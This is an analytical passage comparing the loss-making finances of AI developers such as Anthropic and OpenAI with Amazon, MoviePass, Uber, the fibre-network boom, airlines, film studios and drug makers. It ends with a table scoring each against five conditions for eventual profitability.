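Companies that ask investors to fund years of losses can cite Amazon as a precedent. Lee recalls that Mitch Lowe, the chief executive of MoviePass, did so in 2018, when the cinema subscription service was losing $21 million a month. *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, a series by Horan (2025), a transport analyst and long-standing critic of Uber, reports that in 2019 the company told investors it expected to become the "Amazon of Transportation". MoviePass collapsed, while Uber eventually made a profit.

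A precedent chosen because its company survived proves little. If 100 companies lose money for eight years and ten survive, the 90 that failed also delayed profit. The precedent is useful only if whatever saved that company could also save an AI developer.

### Amazon around 2001

Amazon's operating loss peaked at $864 million in 2000. The table groups the costs in Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*.

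| $ million | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,640 | 2,762 | 3,122 |
| Gross profit | 291 | 656 | 799 |
| Warehouses, packing and customer service | −237 | −415 | −374 |
| Marketing, technology and administration | −406 | −558 | −469 |
| Acquisitions, restructuring and pay in shares | −254 | −547 | −368 |
| Operating loss | −606 | −864 | −412 |

Amazon sold most goods for more than it paid for them. Its gross margin rose from 18 per cent in 1999 to 26 per cent in 2001 (26 is the annual report's figure; Lee gives 21). New product lines could sell below cost at first. Electronics, tools and kitchen goods had a gross margin of −13 per cent in 1999, the year Amazon launched them, and 14 per cent in 2001.

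Gross margin overstates how profitable Amazon's sales were, because the company recorded the costs of packing, warehouse staff and card fees separately, and much of that spending rises with sales. After paying these costs, Amazon kept 3 cents of each dollar of sales in 1999 and 14 cents in 2001, so it met condition 1, though only narrowly at first.

Some of Amazon's spending produced no lasting value. Acquisitions added at least $506 million to its 2000 loss, including a $184 million write-down on companies that proved to be worth less than Amazon paid. Spending on customers worked better. Amazon served 25 million customer accounts in 2001, up from 14 million in 1999, while spending less on marketing.

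In January 2001 Amazon announced about 1,300 job cuts and closed a warehouse in Georgia. Its sales growth fell from 68 to 13 per cent that year, and its operating loss halved. In 2002 Amazon made an operating profit of $64 million, and its sales grew by 26 per cent.

Amazon could cut back quickly because it had committed to little spending in advance. It sold and replaced its stock 16 times a year, so it held about 23 days' worth and could match its orders to demand within weeks. It still owed $121 million on leases for space and equipment it no longer needed, but that was less than 4 per cent of a year's sales. By contrast, Anthropic's commitments for the next year exceed a year's revenue at its latest rate.

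Amazon was also lucky in the timing of its funding. It sold a large issue of bonds in February 2000, in a quarter when its shares reached $91.50. The shares fell below $6 in the third quarter of 2001, when lenders might well have refused to buy the bonds. Amazon ended that year with $1.0 billion in cash and securities and $2.16 billion of debt.

### MoviePass

MoviePass charged $9.95 a month for a film a day and paid cinemas the full price of each ticket. The *Quarterly Report* (2018) of Helios and Matheson Analytics, which owned MoviePass, lists revenue of $123.6 million and a cost of revenue of $314.7 million for the first half of 2018. The company spent $2.55 for each dollar of sales, or about $25 a month to provide a $9.95 subscription.

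Growth could not lower that cost, because cinemas charged the same price per ticket however many customers MoviePass had. Its owner, Helios and Matheson Analytics, advanced it $112.7 million between 16 April and 30 June, or about $1.5 million a day, according to the owner's earlier *Quarterly Report* (2018). By August, Helios and Matheson had merged every 250 of its shares into one, and Screen Daily reported that even the merged shares were trading for less than ten cents.

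MoviePass then limited members to three films a month, and the cost of delivering a dollar of sales fell to $1.35 in the third quarter. This was probably a slight underestimate, since the owner later cut its reported revenue for the first nine months from $204.9 million to $198.3 million (Fortune, 2019). But members had joined for the cheap tickets, and their number fell from more than 3 million to about 225,000, according to leaked data in Business Insider's *MoviePass' parent company says it lost over $266 million last year*.

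A negative gross margin is most dangerous when a company has no way to make its product more cheaply. MoviePass was in that position because it had to buy tickets at prices that cinemas set. Anthropic's gross margin was also negative in 2024, but it could reduce the cost of producing tokens with better chips and software.

The closest current equivalent to MoviePass is a start-up that charges a flat fee for unlimited use of another company's AI model. Like MoviePass, it pays its supplier for everything its customers use. However, token prices fall, whereas cinema ticket prices rarely do.

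### Uber

Uber's accumulated losses stood at $32.8 billion at the end of 2022, more than a decade after the company began. In 2023 Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion on revenue of $37.3 billion. OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and the second and third quarters of 2026 alone exceed Uber's accumulated losses.

Drivers' pay is the largest cost of a ride, and Horan attributes most of Uber's recovery to a change in how it splits fares with drivers. Uber kept 22 per cent of what customers paid in 2018 and 2019, and 28 per cent from 2022. On a $20 fare, that change moved $1.20 from the driver to Uber.

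By Horan's figures, Uber's net loss fell from 43 per cent of revenue in 2019 to 6 per cent in 2022. He calculates that the 2022 loss would have been 34 per cent if Uber had kept its old split with drivers. On that estimate, the new split would account for 28 points of the 37-point improvement, and cost cuts would account for the other nine.

The estimate is rough. Uber records most driver bonuses as its own costs, so its share of fares overstates what it keeps. In March 2022, it also changed how its British business worked, which probably raised reported revenue more than it raised Uber's earnings from each ride.

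Sherwood News gives more weight to cost control. Uber cut staff during the pandemic, sold its self-driving unit for $4 billion and became more careful with discounts and driver incentives. Uber didn't have to pay for idle cars while it cut costs, because drivers supply the cars and earn nothing when nobody wants a ride. Uber's own capital spending was $223 million in 2023, or 0.6 per cent of revenue.

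Horan argues that Uber could not have become profitable without the market power it gained by outspending its rivals. Lyft still competes with Uber, so he overstates the case when he calls Uber totally immune from competition. But Lyft also raised the share of fares it keeps, from 32 to 36 per cent in 2024, so competition between the two companies did not protect drivers. Scale does not seem to have made rides much cheaper to provide, either. Uber handled 63 per cent more trips in 2024 than in 2019, but its total expenses per trip rose by 24 per cent, roughly in line with American consumer prices.

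An AI developer would find it hard to copy Uber, which took a larger share from millions of drivers who each had little bargaining power. Anthropic buys its computing from companies such as Google and Amazon, under contracts that set minimum payments, and many of its customers already pay OpenAI as well. But better chips and software keep lowering the cost of a token, so a developer can improve its margin without taking anything from its suppliers.

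Uber's costs may come to resemble an AI developer's. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber expects to commit $10 billion to bringing self-driving cars to market, and that its partners have committed 120,000 cars. A driver without passengers costs Uber nothing, but somebody has to pay for a robotaxi even when it is empty.

### Fibre networks around 2000

Telecom companies built their networks before they had the traffic to fill them. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and links both to changes in technology and regulation, which made demand very hard to forecast.

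One popular forecast, which the US Commerce Department repeated, was that internet traffic would double every 100 days. At that rate it would grow about 44-fold in 18 months. If it doubled once a year instead, it would grow 2.8-fold, and a network built for the forecast would be 94 per cent empty. By 2002 companies were using only 2.7 per cent of the fibre they had laid in the previous few years, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?*

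Telecom companies had borrowed to build the cables that sat unused, and the debt drove many of them into bankruptcy. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the bust, puts the companies' debt at $650 billion, with defaults on $14 billion of bonds so far that year. PBS's *Boom and Bust* describes the auction of office property from Winstar, a provider of high-speed internet access and one of hundreds of companies that failed.

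Those failures made it harder for the survivors to recover. According to Caslon Analytics, a transatlantic cable that 360networks built for $850 million later sold for $18 million. An owner who paid 2 per cent of the construction cost can profit at prices that would ruin a company still repaying the full cost. Customers benefited, and Amazon's annual report lists market overcapacity as one reason its data and telecom services became cheaper in 2001.

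*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* disputes part of this history. It finds that American long-distance companies did not physically build too many routes, and that they entered too many only if the count includes lines they swapped with or leased from each other. Most of the fibre could still have been unused, because a count of route miles ignores how many fibres each cable contains. AI announcements can similarly mislead, since the same data centre may be counted in both a cloud company's capital spending and a developer's commitments.

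The networks did become useful. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) describes how Lumen, an American network company, is running new fibre through conduit that Level 3 laid 25 years earlier. By early 2026 Lumen had signed nearly $13 billion of private network deals, according to Lightwave's *Lumen further cements its AI networking presence*. But Lumen acquired most of the network it now uses rather than building it. It bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Lumen to acquire Alkira to accelerate its push into multi-cloud*. Investors who paid for the original networks may have been right about demand and still lost their money.

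AI companies have less time to find customers for their chips than fibre companies had for their conduit. If a chip lasts five years and a conduit lasts 25, two years without use would take up 40 per cent of the chip's life but only 8 per cent of the conduit's. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), an individual's research note, also points out that costly short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of AI than it did of fibre. It adds that operating cash flow, rather than debt, pays for most of the AI build-out. That is becoming less reassuring, because the big cloud companies' capital spending exceeded their cash flow in the second quarter of 2026.

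AI developers have an important advantage over the telecom companies because customers are already using their capacity. Anthropic has had to pay extra for more capacity. It also had $2.4 billion of interest income in the first nine months of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion. Its long contracts would still hurt it if there were a glut of computing capacity. A rival that had committed to less could rent idle chips cheaply, as Amazon bought cheap telecom services, and undercut Anthropic, which would still be paying the old price.

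### Airlines

Strauss and O'Reilly's comparison with airlines explains why profit can swing so much from quarter to quarter, and it helps explain how prices could collapse. Suppose a flight with 150 seats costs $15,000 however many people are on board, plus $20 per passenger for fuel and handling. With 100 passengers, the airline breaks even at a fare of $170. The other 50 seats will be worthless after take-off, so the airline gains by selling them for anything above $20.

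A rival with empty seats has the same reason to cut fares. If both charge $100, even a full flight loses $3,000. Neither airline can easily avoid these losses by flying less, because it still has to pay for its aircraft.

An unused hour of chip time, like an empty airline seat, can't be sold later, so a developer with idle chips could gain from any price above the small extra cost of running them. So far a shortage of chips has discouraged deep price cuts. Developers can also use spare chips for research. Customers still pay about six times as much for closed models as for open ones, whereas many air passengers take the cheapest seat.

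Chips also lose value much faster than aircraft, which can fly for more than twenty years and can often be passed on to another airline when their owner no longer needs them. But software can make the same chip produce more tokens every year, while an aircraft's seating capacity stays about the same. Epoch AI estimates that each unit of computing power can support about 77 per cent more agents than a year ago. That lowers costs, but it can also create spare capacity even when nobody buys another chip.

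### Films and drugs

Armstrong compares Anthropic to a film studio because its models age quickly, and writes that anyone who thinks the company is worth more than a trillion dollars must believe it can keep producing better models than everyone else more or less forever.

The shorter a product's life, the more a company must spend each year to replace it. If a product costs $1 billion to develop and sells well for ten years, the company must spend an average of $100 million a year on replacements. If it sells well for only six months, the company must spend $2 billion a year. Such a business can still make money, but each product has to earn back its cost quickly.

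Drug companies have more time than AI developers to profit from their research. A patent lasts twenty years, and although trials use up many of them, rivals cannot sell the same drug for the rest, so a drug company that stopped its research would go on earning for years. Anthropic has no such protection, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average.

Film studios own the copyright to their films, but a new film usually earns much of its money early. Studios release many films so that a hit can pay for several flops. A frontier developer puts much of its research money into a few models and has fewer chances to recover from a bad one.

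Developers have some advantages over film studios. They can reuse much of what they learned from one model in the next, and customers who stop using an old model often move to the same developer's new one. A studio has to build a new audience for each film that isn't a sequel.

### The cases side by side

Anthropic's costs resemble an airline's more than a software company's, because its profit depends heavily on whether demand matches the capacity it ordered a year or more earlier. Its need to replace its models is more like a film studio's need for new films. OpenAI is more like Uber before 2020, with large losses and a thin margin on sales, but it has no obvious way to take a larger share from its suppliers.

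The scores below are judgements. The scores for Amazon, MoviePass and the telecom companies apply to the years described above, while the rest apply to a typical established software company, airline, studio or drug maker.

| | 1. A sale brings in more than it costs | 2. Spending goes on earning | 3. The company can cut spending | 4. Customers stay and the margin holds | 5. Funding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
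| Software | Yes: gross margins of 75 to 85% | Yes: customers pay for years | Yes: it can stop most growth spending within months | Mostly: switching is a nuisance | Usually: losses are small and many customers prepay |
| Amazon, around 2001 | Yes: 14 cents per dollar left after warehouse costs | Mostly: customers stayed, but acquisitions lost value | Mostly: it held little stock and had few unused leases | Mostly: margin rose despite price cuts | Yes: it borrowed before its shares collapsed |
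| MoviePass, 2018 | No: $2.55 of cost per dollar of sales | No: it paid for tickets that members had already used | Partly: it capped visits, but members left | No: they had joined for the low price | No: its owner's shares became almost worthless |
| Uber | Doubtful before 2020, yes now | Partly: it won market share, but sold its self-driving unit | Yes: drivers supply the cars | Yes: it now keeps more of each fare | Yes: investors covered about $33bn of losses |
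| Telecom companies, around 2000 | Yes at first: extra traffic cost little to carry | Yes, but mostly for later owners | No: they had already laid the cables and borrowed the money | No: a glut cut prices | No: many defaulted |
| Airlines | Yes: an extra passenger costs little | Partly: aircraft last, but high fares may not | Partly: aircraft payments continue | No: many passengers choose by price | Varies: a slump quickly uses up cash |
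| Film studios | Yes: another viewing costs little | Partly: films earn much of their money early | Mostly: they can make fewer films | Partly: copyright protects a film, but the next needs a new audience | Usually: hits pay for flops |
| Drug makers | Yes: most pills are cheap to make | Yes, until the patent ends | Mostly: they can stop trials | Yes, until the patent ends | Usually: older drugs pay for research |
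| Anthropic | Yes: 85% gross margin, less after the cloud companies' share | Partly: models age in months, but sales nearly cover research | Mostly no: it owes nearly all of next year's $70.7bn | Partly: customers spend far more, but few have to stay | Yes for now: it has about $249bn |
| OpenAI | Yes, narrowly: 39% gross margin in early 2026 | Not yet: GPT-5 earned back two-fifths of its research cost in four months | Doubtful: its 2026 compute commitments exceed its revenue | Partly: it has many users, but has cut prices sharply | Until 2028 or 2029, unless it raises more or loses less |
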